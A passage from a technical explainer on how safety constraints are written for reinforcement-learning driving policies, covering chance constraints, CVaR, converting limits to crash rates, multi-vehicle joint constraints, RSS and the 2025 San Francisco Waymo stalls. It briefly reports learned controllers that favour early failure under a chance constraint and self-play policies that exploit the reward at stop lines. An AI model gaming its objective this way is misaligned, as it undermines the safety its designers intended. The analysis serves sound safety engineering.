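Discounting allows more late violations, and both forms allow a few terrible episodes among many good ones. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example where a sum is the right quantity to limit, in which an electric car must reach a charger before it uses all the energy in its battery. Danger often doesn't add up the way energy does. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set a minimum on accumulated distance, so long gaps can make up for dangerously short ones.

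An expected cost is also an average over infinitely many drives. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint doesn't guarantee a cost below the limit on any particular run, and that its experiments can only estimate the expectation from a finite number of runs. The paper proves a result that holds "with high probability", but this is the probability that every policy chosen during learning meets the limit on average, which is easy to mistake for the probability of a safe drive.

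### The probability of a violation

A limit on the probability of any violation counts episodes instead of steps:

$$
\Pr(c_t>0 \text{ for some } t)\le\delta .
$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, policy B passes and policy A fails. Policy B would still pass if it drove too close for all 200 steps of its two bad episodes, because this limit doesn't depend on how bad a failed episode is.

When an episode ends at its first violation, as it often does with a collision, the total cost is either 0 or 1. The average cost then equals the probability of a violation, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves, so standard training methods for average costs apply. When violations can last for many steps, the average number of violating steps per episode is at least as large as the share of episodes with a violation. Keeping the average below 0.05 therefore keeps the probability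 below 0.05, but it also rules out policy B, which meets the probability limit with an average of 1. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds that indicate a better trade-off between reward and safety when the probability is limited directly.

A per-step allowance is easy to misjudge, since requiring 99% of steps to be safe still allows two violating steps in every 200-step episode. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that safety on average is necessary for a safe run but not sufficient. To guarantee a violation probability of at most 1% over the whole episode, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides that 1% by the number of steps, which gives 0.00005 per step here. Discounting weakens the guarantee, because a violation near the end has little weight while the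 allowance builds up from the start. For 200 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's formula guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 3.2%. Cutting the allowance to about 0.000016 per step restores the 1% bound but makes the policy more cautious.

A limit on the probability of failure can also reward a controller for failing. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows this outside driving, with controllers that had to keep a running cost low while breaking a safety constraint in no more than a set share of runs. In one environment, the runs that broke the constraint had an average running cost of 0.96, compared with 16.38 for those that kept it. Failing early kept the running cost low, so the optimisation favoured it. When the researchers optimised only the running cost of successful runs, this advantage disappeared and the average for failed runs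 rose to 6.85. A permitted collision rate could similarly reward a car for colliding in the episodes where waiting would lose the most reward.

### The worst episodes and the worst moment

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes. Write $C$ for the total cost of an episode, $\alpha$ for the share of episodes that count as the worst, and $F^{-1}(u)$ for the cost that a share $u$ of episodes does not exceed. The limit is then

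$$
\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du\ \le\ d .
$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a limit of 5, policy A passes and policy B fails. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) sets such a limit on the undiscounted cost of an episode and uses discounting only in the network that estimates future cost. The limit permits frequent mild harm, such as policy A's violation in every episode.

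Papers differ in how they define $\alpha$. The worst 5% corresponds to $\alpha = 0.95$ in the robot navigation paper but to $\alpha = 0.05$ in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An engineer who copies 0.95 from the first convention into the second limits the average of the worst 95% of episodes, which is nearly the plain average. The second paper also uses a common shorthand, the average over all episodes at or above the 95% quantile. This shorthand gives the wrong value when most episodes tie at zero. For policy B the quantile is 0, so the average includes every episode and comes to 1 instead of 20. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists the quantile itself, called value at risk, as another quantity to limit, but at the 95% level it is 0 for policy B despite the two bad episodes.

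CVaR adds nothing when the only cost is a collision that ends the episode. Every failed episode then has a cost of 1, so the average of the worst 5% is 20 times the collision rate, up to a maximum of 1. CVaR is useful when some failures are worse than others, as with impact energy or time spent too close. It needs more data than a plain average, since the worst 5% of 100 episodes is five episodes.

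To limit how badly a vehicle breaks a rule, the engineer can use the peak violation. With $h$ for the safety margin, here the gap minus 10 m, the limit is

$$
\max_t\,\max(0,-h(x_t))\le d .
$$

Limiting the peak shortfall ignores duration, so being 0.5 m short for a whole drive counts the same as being 0.5 m short once. In random traffic, the engineer must also choose between limiting the average peak and limiting the peak of every episode. Policy B has a lower average peak than policy A (0.12 m versus 0.5 m), but its largest peak is twelve times policy A's.

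Setting the peak limit to zero in every episode gives the strictest form, $h(x_t)\ge 0$ at every step. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, argue that driving calls for this form, because a single violation can be catastrophic. They judge a policy by its worst margin over an entire run:

$$
V(x_0)=\min_t\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}h(x_t) .
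$$

The discount factor $\gamma_h$ helps the learning algorithm converge. It shrinks a late breach but can't change its sign. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, a 1 m breach after 15 s counts as minus 0.22 m and still violates the constraint, whereas a discounted sum could stay within its limit despite the breach. The strict form still permits any danger that the margin doesn't measure. For example, a car that follows another at 30 m/s with a gap of 11 m meets the constraint at every step.

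### Converting a limit into kilometres

A collision limit is hard to interpret without converting it into distance driven. If each episode covers 200 m, an undiscounted limit of 0.05 collisions per episode allows an average of one collision every 20 episodes, or every 4 km. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives averages of about 800,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers and 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. Matching the San Francisco figure would require a limit of about 0.000008, or one collision in 124,000 episodes.

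The conversion works only for a cost that counts collisions. A limit on time spent too close can't be expressed in collisions unless someone measures how often close driving ends in a crash. Converting a discounted limit also requires knowing when collisions happen. With several vehicles, the engineer has to state whose distance counts. If four connected vehicles each drive 200 m per episode and there is one collision in 20 episodes, the rate is one collision per 16 km of combined driving. Junctions have more conflicts per kilometre than most roads, so a rate measured only at junctions overstates the rate for a whole journey.

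Safety standards don't supply the number either. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* examined two standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, and found that neither defines safety in a way that a designer could use in a reward or objective function.

### The crash rates that rewards accepted

Knox and colleagues did a similar conversion in 2021 for rewards with a collision penalty. Their break-even point is the success probability $p$ at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked. Writing $G$ for the total reward of each outcome,

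$$
G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash}) .
$$

They assume that a crash happens halfway through a trip of length $L$. At the break-even point, the distance per collision is then

$$
\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\Big)L .
$$

In the earlier example with a collision penalty of 150, the break-even point was $p = 0.5$. With 200 m trips, driving earns more reward than parking as long as the car travels more than 300 m per collision. Raising that threshold to 24,800 km requires a penalty of 12.4 million.

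Knox and colleagues could analyse nine published reward functions. Even under the most cautious, a policy would count as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. The designers had probably never made the calculation. All eight teams that explained their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. Engineers could set a cost limit the same way, by raising it until the car stops hesitating. The limit would then reflect what the algorithm can do, without anyone having judged whether the resulting crash rate is acceptable. Only one of the ten papers they examined in detail fully stated the reward, discount factor, end conditions and step length, and a reader needs most of these to convert between a cost limit and a crash rate.

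Some later work calculates the penalty instead of guessing it. Hu and colleagues subtract just 1 from the reward for a collision, which a car in their simplest scenarios earns back in one step at 10 m/s. For learning, however, they replace the future value of an unsafe state with $-c^*$, where

$$
c^*=\frac{(1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max}-r_{\min}+(1-\gamma)\,\lambda}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{H}} .
$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, $\lambda$ is the multiplier and $H$ is a number of steps. The formula makes a car that earns the highest reward for $H$ steps and then crashes score no better than one that earns the lowest reward forever. Staying parked therefore scores at least as well as driving when a crash is certain within $H$ steps, but driving can still score better when a crash is only likely. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of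 0.99, $H = 10$ and a multiplier of zero, the penalty is 10.6, while full reward forever is worth 100. A car that would otherwise earn nothing would then have a higher expected score if it moved, even at a one-off crash risk of up to 90%. The separate limit on the risk score is meant to control such risks.

Newer systems still have reward faults. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, by having copies of a policy drive among each other. In constructed tests, the policies got through intersections without collisions, but they had faults that a collision limit would not have caught. They exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

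*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compared a simple reward, for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, with a more elaborate one that also covered comfort and lane position. Policies trained with either reward had low collision rates among vehicles driven by the same kind of policy, close to zero for the simple reward, but these results did not carry over to traffic that followed a standard rule-based driver model. The number of kilometres per collision therefore depends on the surrounding traffic as well as the policy, and an engineer who states a limit should also specify the traffic it applies to.

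### Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider a policy whose total reward $R$ is between $-1$ and $1$ on a drive without an accident and $-r$ on a drive with one. If accidents have probability $p$, they contribute $-pr$ to the average reward. When $pr$ is far below 1, a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres can score higher than a careful one. To make crashes rare, the penalty $r$ must therefore be much larger than $1/p$.

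The variance follows from two bounds. Accidents alone contribute $pr^2$ to the average of $R^2$, and the average of $R$ is at most $pr + (1-p)$ in size. So

$$
\mathrm{Var}[R]\ \ge\ pr^2-\big(pr+1-p\big)^2\ \approx\ pr^2 .
$$

With one accident in 100,000 episodes and a penalty of one million, $pr$ is 10 and the variance is about ten million. The standard deviation is over 3,000, while the score otherwise lies between $-1$ and $1$. Estimating the average to within 1 takes about ten million episodes, roughly a thousand times as many as in the pre-training run of Xu and colleagues. Any method that learns from ordinary samples needs at least $1/p$ episodes, because accidents occur on average once in that many.

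The same problem remains when collisions are a separate cost with a limit. A collision then has a cost of 1, which keeps the variance tiny, but the engineer has to measure a tiny average. Estimating a collision rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% also takes about ten million episodes. During training, the multiplier plays the role of $r$, so the large swings return if the multiplier has to grow as large as $r$. The argument therefore applies to any cost that consists only of rare crashes, with or without a limit.

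The objection is much weaker for a cost that rises before a crash. If one episode in 100 contains a near miss, 10,000 episodes are enough to estimate the near-miss rate with the same 10% precision. The limit then applies to near misses, so its value for safety depends on how well they predict crashes. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) instead proposes estimating the policy update from critical events alone, because ordinary driving contributes nothing to it on average and only adds noise. The engineer must then know which events are critical and how often they occur in real traffic.

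More computing power has also made it possible to simulate enough driving for very rare accidents to occur. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a system called GigaFlow accumulates 1.6 billion km of simulated driving in ten days. If that distance were divided into 200 m episodes, an accident with a probability of one in 100,000 per episode would occur about 80,000 times, and one with a probability of one in a billion, the target in the 2016 paper, would occur about eight times.

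Large penalties cause problems even when collisions are common enough to learn from. In an experiment in *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), adding a collision penalty to the running cost made the predicted value jump between safe and unsafe states. The network's predictions were so far off that the researchers divided them by 20 to plot them beside the true values.

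Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety constraints should be enforced outside the learned policy. In their design, the policy chooses goals such as a target speed, a lane position and which cars to let through. A conventional planner then looks for a trajectory that meets those goals, rejecting any that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time.

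The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the predictions. A connected vehicle can broadcast its intended route, but the unconnected vehicle at the example crossing may do something the planner didn't predict. The planned trajectories in the experiments covered just one second, while a car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 2.3 s to stop, so a trajectory can be free of conflict for its full second and still end where a crash is unavoidable. The design also needs a fallback for when no trajectory satisfies the constraints. The merging experiment is presented as a demonstration that others can't reproduce, since it used proprietary software and data.

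### Limits that respond to risk and uncertainty

Recent driving studies put more weight on bad outcomes, or tighten the safety condition when the policy is unsure. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, do both at a simulated intersection without signals. Their policy maximises the average of the worst 25% of predicted returns, and each collision subtracts 50 from the return. This applies CVaR to the reward, so the designer chooses what share of outcomes to average without specifying how much harm is permitted.

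They add a barrier condition, which limits how fast the safety margin may shrink, and adjust it by a slack $\delta(\sigma)$ that depends on the uncertainty $\sigma$. Leaving out a learned correction for model error, the condition on the margin at step $k$ is

$$
h_{k+1}-h_k+0.1\,h_k+\delta(\sigma)\ge 0 .
$$

The slack is zero at the 95th percentile of uncertainty, positive below it and negative above it. The condition is therefore looser than the standard one about 95% of the time and stricter in the most uncertain 5%. A constant positive slack lets the margin fall to minus ten times the slack, so the strict guarantee no longer holds when the policy is confident. The margin includes a distance buffer, so a small negative margin does not necessarily mean a collision.

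The results come from an ordinary test and a second test with denser traffic and only left turns. A violation is an episode that ends in a failure such as a collision or a breach of traffic rules.

| Method | Success | Timed out | Violations | Violations, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return, several critics | 78.9% | 5.9% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Multiplier with a cost limit of 0.2 | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 23.1% |
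| Worst 25% of returns, no barrier | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 15.5% |
| Barrier without uncertainty adjustment | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Worst 25% of returns, adjusted barrier | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 7.9% |

Focusing on the worst 25% of returns reduced violations without causing more timeouts, and the adjusted barrier roughly halved violations again. The fixed barrier mostly kept the car from crossing. Using a much smaller share of returns made the car freeze in normal traffic, while using the full average led to more violations. Even the best result was one violation in 22 crossings.

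In the second row, the cost limit is 0.2 and a collision has a cost of 5, so the limit allows collisions in at most one in 25 episodes, or 4%, before discounting. The violation rate of 12.4% suggests that the policy either exceeded the limit or met it because discounting reduced the cost of late violations.

Hu and colleagues limit the risk score, which combines predicted cost, weighted at 0.9, with uncertainty. Their limit of 0.5 allows a predicted cost of up to 0.56 with no uncertainty and 0.44 with maximum uncertainty, so uncertainty tightens the limit only modestly. They interpret predicted cost as the probability of a violation, and if taken literally, this makes 0.5 a very loose limit.

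Their policy did much better than that. On a route with two signalled intersections in heavy traffic, it collided in 3% of test episodes, compared with 21% for a standard multiplier method and 26% for the same algorithm without a constraint. A simple rule-based driver also collided in 3% but completed slightly fewer trips. The method also includes a learned traffic model and the calculated crash penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much the limit contributed.

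### Limits of zero

Some states make a limit of zero collisions unreachable, even if any collision is unacceptable. Li and Azizan distinguish the states that satisfy a safety requirement now from the smaller set in which the vehicles can keep satisfying it forever. A car at 50 km/h with a stopped vehicle 10 m ahead is in the first set but outside the second, because it needs 16 m to stop. If the car has no room to swerve, no policy can prevent the crash. Such situations keep the average collision cost above zero, as do unavoidable crashes caused by other drivers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (2023) likewise treats safety at every step as impractical in a random environment, and instead requires the vehicle to stay safe over a coming time window with a chosen probability.

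Zero also breaks the usual training method. After each round, the multiplier changes in proportion to the measured cost minus the limit:

$$
\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big),
$$

where $\hat J_c$ is the measured average cost and $\eta$ a step size. Costs are never negative, so with $d = 0$ the bracket $\hat J_c-d$ is never negative and the multiplier can't fall. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this one-way movement as a source of instability. Early in training, when the policy collides often, the multiplier climbs, and it stays high after the policy improves. If some collisions are unavoidable, it climbs for as long as training lasts, and progress counts for less and less. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports similarly poor performance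 with several agents.

Testing also cannot confirm that a policy's collision rate is zero. If 1,000 independent 200 m episodes pass without a collision, the true rate could still be about 0.3% per episode at the 95% confidence level, or one collision every 67 km.

Li and Azizan give the vehicles different objectives in different states. The vehicles maximise reward under the strict constraint where they can stay safe, and minimise the violation elsewhere. The theory assumes that the vehicles' actions fully determine the next state. But an unconnected vehicle can force a car into a state with no safe action even when the car has made no mistake, so the limit on the probability of that needs to be above zero.

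## Writing constraints on the traffic as a whole

Suppose all four connected vehicles reach the example crossing at the same moment, one from each side, and each gives way to the vehicle on its right. All four stop and wait for one another. Every cost based on collisions, gaps or time to collision is zero, but none of them can cross, and neither can an ambulance behind them.

An individual constraint limits one vehicle's safety cost, so it misses this outcome unless the engineer includes the other vehicles in that cost. A joint constraint limits a quantity that depends on several vehicles, such as the gap between two of them, the number inside the junction, or the time since a vehicle last got through.

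### Whose actions count in a vehicle's cost

The literature defines the cost of vehicle $i$ in two ways:

$$
\text{own-action cost: } C^i(s_t,a^i_t), \qquad
\text{joint-action cost: } C^i(s_t,a^1_t,\dots,a^n_t) .
$$

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu and colleagues) uses the own-action cost, as does *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated test tasks. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) uses the joint-action cost.

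Vehicles 1 and 2 are waiting to enter the crossing on conflicting routes. Either can safely enter alone, but it is dangerous for both to enter together. A joint-action cost can be 1 when both enter and 0 otherwise. An own-action cost has to assign one number to "vehicle 1 enters", whatever vehicle 2 does. If that number is 0, and vehicle 2's is too, both can enter together without incurring a cost in that step. If it is 1, vehicle 1 incurs a cost even when it enters alone.

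As with the car that runs a red light, the own-action cost can count the hazard one step later, once both vehicles are in the junction. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay reduces the cost's weight by only 1%. This works for any hazard that can be identified from the vehicles' positions and speeds, including contact and short gaps. But if the simulator ends the episode at a collision, the engineer must explicitly add the cost of the final state, or the sum will stop one step before the crash.

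Hazards that arise from the vehicles' actions are harder to express. The barrier condition that Xu and Alrifaee used as a penalty depends on both vehicles' accelerations. If two vehicles heading for the same spot each accelerate at 4 m/s², the gap after 0.1 s is only 4 cm shorter than at constant speed, although they may already be badly violating the condition. An own-action cost can include the condition only if the engineer stores the previous actions in the state.

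The choice also affects how the vehicles learn. Gu and colleagues estimate the future cost of vehicle 1's action by averaging over what the other vehicles might do. If vehicle 2 enters half the time, vehicle 1's expected cost of entering is about 0.5, even when vehicle 2 waits.

Neither definition produces a joint constraint by itself. Zhu and colleagues let each cost depend on everybody's actions but still set one limit per vehicle. They add the costs into a team cost to measure the safety of the whole system, and they define a measure of how far the effects of several vehicles' actions fail to add up:

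$$
\Delta_{\text{joint}}-\sum_i \Delta_i .
$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{joint}}$ is the change in expected team cost when several vehicles change their actions at once, and $\Delta_i$ is the change when only vehicle $i$ does. At the crossing, both vehicles start by waiting, and either can enter alone without raising the cost. If both enter and collide, each incurs a cost of 1, so the measure is 2. This also happens with own-action costs, because the next state depends on both actions.

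To write a joint constraint, the engineer defines one cost for the whole group of vehicles and sets one limit on it. A simple way to fit this into existing software is to give every vehicle a copy of the group cost. A collision between vehicles 3 and 4 then counts in full toward vehicle 1's cost too.

### Clearance between every pair

The most direct joint constraint requires a minimum distance between every two vehicles at every step:

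$$
\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert - D \ge 0 \quad\text{for every pair } i<j ,
$$

where $p_i$ is the centre of vehicle $i$ and $D$ is the required distance between centres. The number of pairs is $n(n-1)/2$, so it rises from 10 at the crossing to 190 for twenty vehicles. Writing one constraint per pair also avoids double counting. If each vehicle has its own cost for being too close, the sum includes every close pair twice.

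The formula treats vehicles as circles, which fit cars poorly. A car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide only fits inside a circle with a radius of at least 2.4 m, so $D$ must be at least 4.8 m. Two cars passing in neighbouring lanes, with centres 3.5 m apart, would violate the constraint. Engineers can instead use rectangles or several smaller circles per car. Like the distance threshold for a single vehicle, the constraint doesn't account for speed unless $D$ increases with it.

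When a connected vehicle and the unconnected vehicle are too close together, the connected one has to restore the clearance, and sometimes it can't without getting too close to a third vehicle.

### Adding up the vehicles' costs

With $J^i$ for the average cost of vehicle $i$ per episode, an engineer can limit the sum, the mean or the maximum over the vehicles:

$$
\sum_{i=1}^{n}J^i\le d, \qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J^i\le d, \qquad \max_i J^i\le d .
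$$

Three hypothetical fleets, each with twenty vehicles, show what each limit detects. A vehicle has a cost of 1 in any episode where it fails, for example by leaving the road. In fleet A, each vehicle fails in 1% of episodes, independently of the others. In fleet B, one vehicle fails in 20% of episodes and the rest never fail. In fleet C, all twenty fail together in 1% of episodes.

| Quantity | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
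|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of average costs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean of average costs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest average cost of any vehicle | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Probability that no vehicle fails | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Failing vehicles per episode with a failure | 1.1 | 1 | 20 |

All three fleets have the same sum and the same mean, but the two measures behave differently when a fleet grows. If twenty vehicles that never fail join fleet B, its mean halves, although the bad vehicle still fails in one episode out of five. The sum doesn't change, so adding safe vehicles doesn't make a limit on the sum easier to meet. Such a limit also becomes stricter per vehicle as traffic increases, which seems right for a junction, where pedestrians are exposed to the total.

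Limiting the maximum rejects fleet B, but it is the same as giving every vehicle an individual limit of $d$. None of the three rejects fleet C, because they average each vehicle's cost over episodes before comparing vehicles. Limiting how many vehicles fail in the same episode does reject it. The probability that three or more fail together is about 0.001 in fleet A, zero in fleet B and 0.01 in fleet C, so a limit of 0.002 rejects only fleet C.

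### The probability that everybody stays safe

A joint limit on probability requires the whole group to get through an episode without a failure:

$$
\Pr(\text{all } n \text{ vehicles stay safe}) \ge 1-\delta .
$$

If vehicle $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the joint probability always lies between two bounds:

$$
1-\sum_i p_i \ \le\ \Pr(\text{all stay safe})\ \le\ 1-\max_i p_i .
$$

If twenty vehicles are each safe with probability 0.99 and their failures are independent, all twenty are safe with probability $0.99^{20}=0.82$. Without independence, this probability is at least $1-20\times0.01=0.80$, because the chance that at least one vehicle fails can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. It is 0.80 if no two vehicles ever fail in the same episode, and 0.99 if all twenty always fail together, as in fleet C.

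Each collision between vehicles involves at least two of them, so their failures are not independent. If every failure is a collision among the twenty vehicles, any episode with a failure has at least two failing vehicles. The average is 0.2 failing vehicles per episode, so at most 10% of episodes can contain a failure, and the lower bound on the probability of a failure-free episode rises to 0.90.

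An engineer who wants all twenty vehicles to be safe with probability 0.99 can allow each one a failure probability of $0.01/20=0.0005$, or one failure in 2,000 episodes. Divided evenly over the 200 steps of an episode, this is 0.0000025 per vehicle per step. Assuming that vehicles fail independently would raise the allowance per vehicle only to 0.000502, so there is little reason to rely on an assumption that traffic often violates.

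### Crowding, speed waves and deadlock

Some hazards depend on how many vehicles are in one place. For an area $A$ such as a junction, the constraint is

$$
N_A(x_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[p_i\in A]\ \le\ N_{\max} \quad\text{at every step,}
$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for a vehicle inside the area and 0 otherwise. Suppose the crossing can hold two vehicles safely and vehicle 1 is already inside. Vehicles 2 and 3 each see one free place and enter in the same step, which makes three. An own-action cost for entering a full junction charges neither of them, because the junction wasn't full when they decided. They can avoid this by announcing their intentions first, or a roadside unit can hand out the places. The unconnected vehicle takes a place without asking, so while it is nearby the connected vehicles may fill only one.

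Braking can also build up along a line of cars. String stability requires that a change in speed does not grow from one car to the next. With $v^*$ for the normal speed and cars numbered from the front,

$$
\max_t |v_{i+1}(t)-v^*| \ \le\ \max_t |v_i(t)-v^*| \quad\text{for every follower.}
$$

If the leading car briefly slows by 2 m/s and each follower's dip in speed is 10% deeper than the one ahead, the dip at follower $k$ is $2\times1.1^k$ m/s. In traffic moving at 13 m/s, the twentieth follower would have to stop, although the leader never went below 11 m/s. Each driver adds only a little to the dip, which grows from 4.7 m/s at the ninth follower to 5.2 m/s at the tenth, so a cost on each driver's own contribution may stay below any threshold.

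An individual rule can still secure string stability, because the inequality compares each car only with the one directly ahead. In mixed traffic, the connected vehicles have to compensate for the others. If four human drivers in a row each amplify a dip in speed by 10%, the dip grows to 1.46 times its original size. A connected vehicle behind them must then reduce the dip it receives to 68% of its size so that the five vehicles together don't amplify it. A message from the leading car makes this easier, since the connected vehicle can start slowing down before the car in front of it brakes.

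A constraint against deadlock requires movement. In the notation of signal temporal logic, with $W$ for the number of vehicles waiting at the junction,

$$
\text{always}\big(W(x_t)>0 \ \Rightarrow\ \text{eventually, within } T,\ \text{some vehicle gets through}\big).
$$

With $T$ set to 10 s, the four vehicles that give way to one another break this constraint after 10 s. The constraint still allows vehicle 4 to wait forever while traffic keeps moving on the other three routes. The engineer can prevent this by setting a maximum wait for every vehicle, but vehicle 4 can meet it only if the others let it in. To prevent a blocked junction, the engineer needs a separate limit on how long any vehicle may stand inside the conflict area. An individual rule that vehicles enter only when the exit has room prevents much of this blocking.

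Without a requirement to move, a policy could meet the other constraints by keeping every vehicle still. However, adding this requirement can make it impossible to meet all the constraints at once, for example when the unconnected vehicle breaks down in the middle of the crossing.

### When rules for each vehicle are enough

RSS is the best-known attempt to derive the safety of all traffic from rules that each vehicle follows alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen on a multi-lane road if every car gives the "proper response" at all times. Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both along the road and sideways. The proper response depends on which distance became too short last. If a car has caught up with another in its lane, it must brake. If two cars side by side are drifting together, they must stop moving towards each other.

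The proof considers one pair of cars at a time, starting when the pair is safe. Before the two can collide, they must enter a dangerous situation, and from then on the proper response keeps them apart until they are safe again or have stopped approaching. The argument then repeats.

Rules for pairs of cars can extend to traffic as a whole only if a car's duties towards its neighbours do not contradict one another. In a single lane, each neighbour sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so the car can satisfy them all by keeping to the lowest limit. If one limit is accelerating at 2 m/s² and another is braking at 4 m/s², braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this could fail if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because the car might then have to accelerate for the one behind and brake for the one in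 front.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every road user complies all the time.
- Every car stays within the bounds on braking, acceleration and response time that the RSS following distance assumes.
- The lanes share the same geometry.
- Hardware and software work without faults.

The simplest version, for one lane, also assumes that no vehicle reverses. At junctions, where routes have different shapes, two proper responses can contradict each other, so RSS adds definitions based on right of way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that the no-collision result extends to junctions, pedestrians and road users hidden from view.

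Compliance by all road users is itself a joint event. If each of twenty road users independently complies throughout an episode with probability 0.99, all twenty comply in only 82% of episodes. Most of the other episodes may still end safely, but the theorem doesn't cover them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, explains that a vehicle that follows a rule is guaranteed to act responsibly, and that the proof of the vehicle's safety assumes everybody else acts responsibly too.

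*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) observes that somebody on the road always drives recklessly. Careful drivers are therefore left with only a theorem about responsibility, that whoever follows the policy won't be to blame for an accident. Delays complicate even this guarantee, because two cars can identify different moments when a situation became dangerous. It also isn't obvious that every accident has such a moment. Connected vehicles that act on messages of different ages could differ in the same way.

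A car that complies with its constraints can also be unable to avoid a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show a car on a motorway with other cars on all sides, which can do nothing to prevent the others from hitting it. A policy that never got into this position would have to keep the car parked.

The theorem covers only collisions, so traffic can comply fully without moving. For example, two cars that meet head-on in a street with room for one must both brake to a stop. While the gap remains unsafe, each may back away but neither may drive forward. The rule for this situation doesn't require either to back away, so both can comply while standing there indefinitely. Congestion doesn't count as a breach either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do want RSS to produce agile driving, and they warn that an overly defensive car, such as one that changes lanes only if nobody else has to adjust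 at all, would confuse human drivers and block traffic. But they pursue agility through their choice of definitions and parameters, and the no-collision proof doesn't establish it.

### Fleets that stopped in traffic

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo introduced these confirmations early in its deployment as an extra precaution. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog added to congestion.

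Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above the usual volume, answers slowed, and some vehicles waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

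According to the filing, 1,593 stops lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of a vehicle unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the vehicle drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest manually. Waymo says that not all the stops happened at dark signals and that some were due to ordinary congestion, so the number caused by waiting for confirmation is unknown. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

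The city's account is more serious. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports from a March 2026 hearing that three or more of the company's cars got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and Waymos blocked fire crews heading to two fires, one of them at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative had told the regulator in January that stalled vehicles obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Both accounts can be true, since even three vehicles from a fleet of 829 can delay emergency services.

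SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. It probably mistook the number of stops for the number of vehicles. But its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with the filing, as 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

The city's dispatchers had to wait for Waymo's staff as well. They called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to the emergency management director quoted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold.

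For a single taxi, waiting for confirmation at a dark junction is cautious and usually brief. The trouble came from a resource that all the taxis shared. If $n$ vehicles each send $q$ requests per minute and $m$ workers each answer $\mu$ per minute, the queue stays short only if

$$
nq < m\mu .
$$

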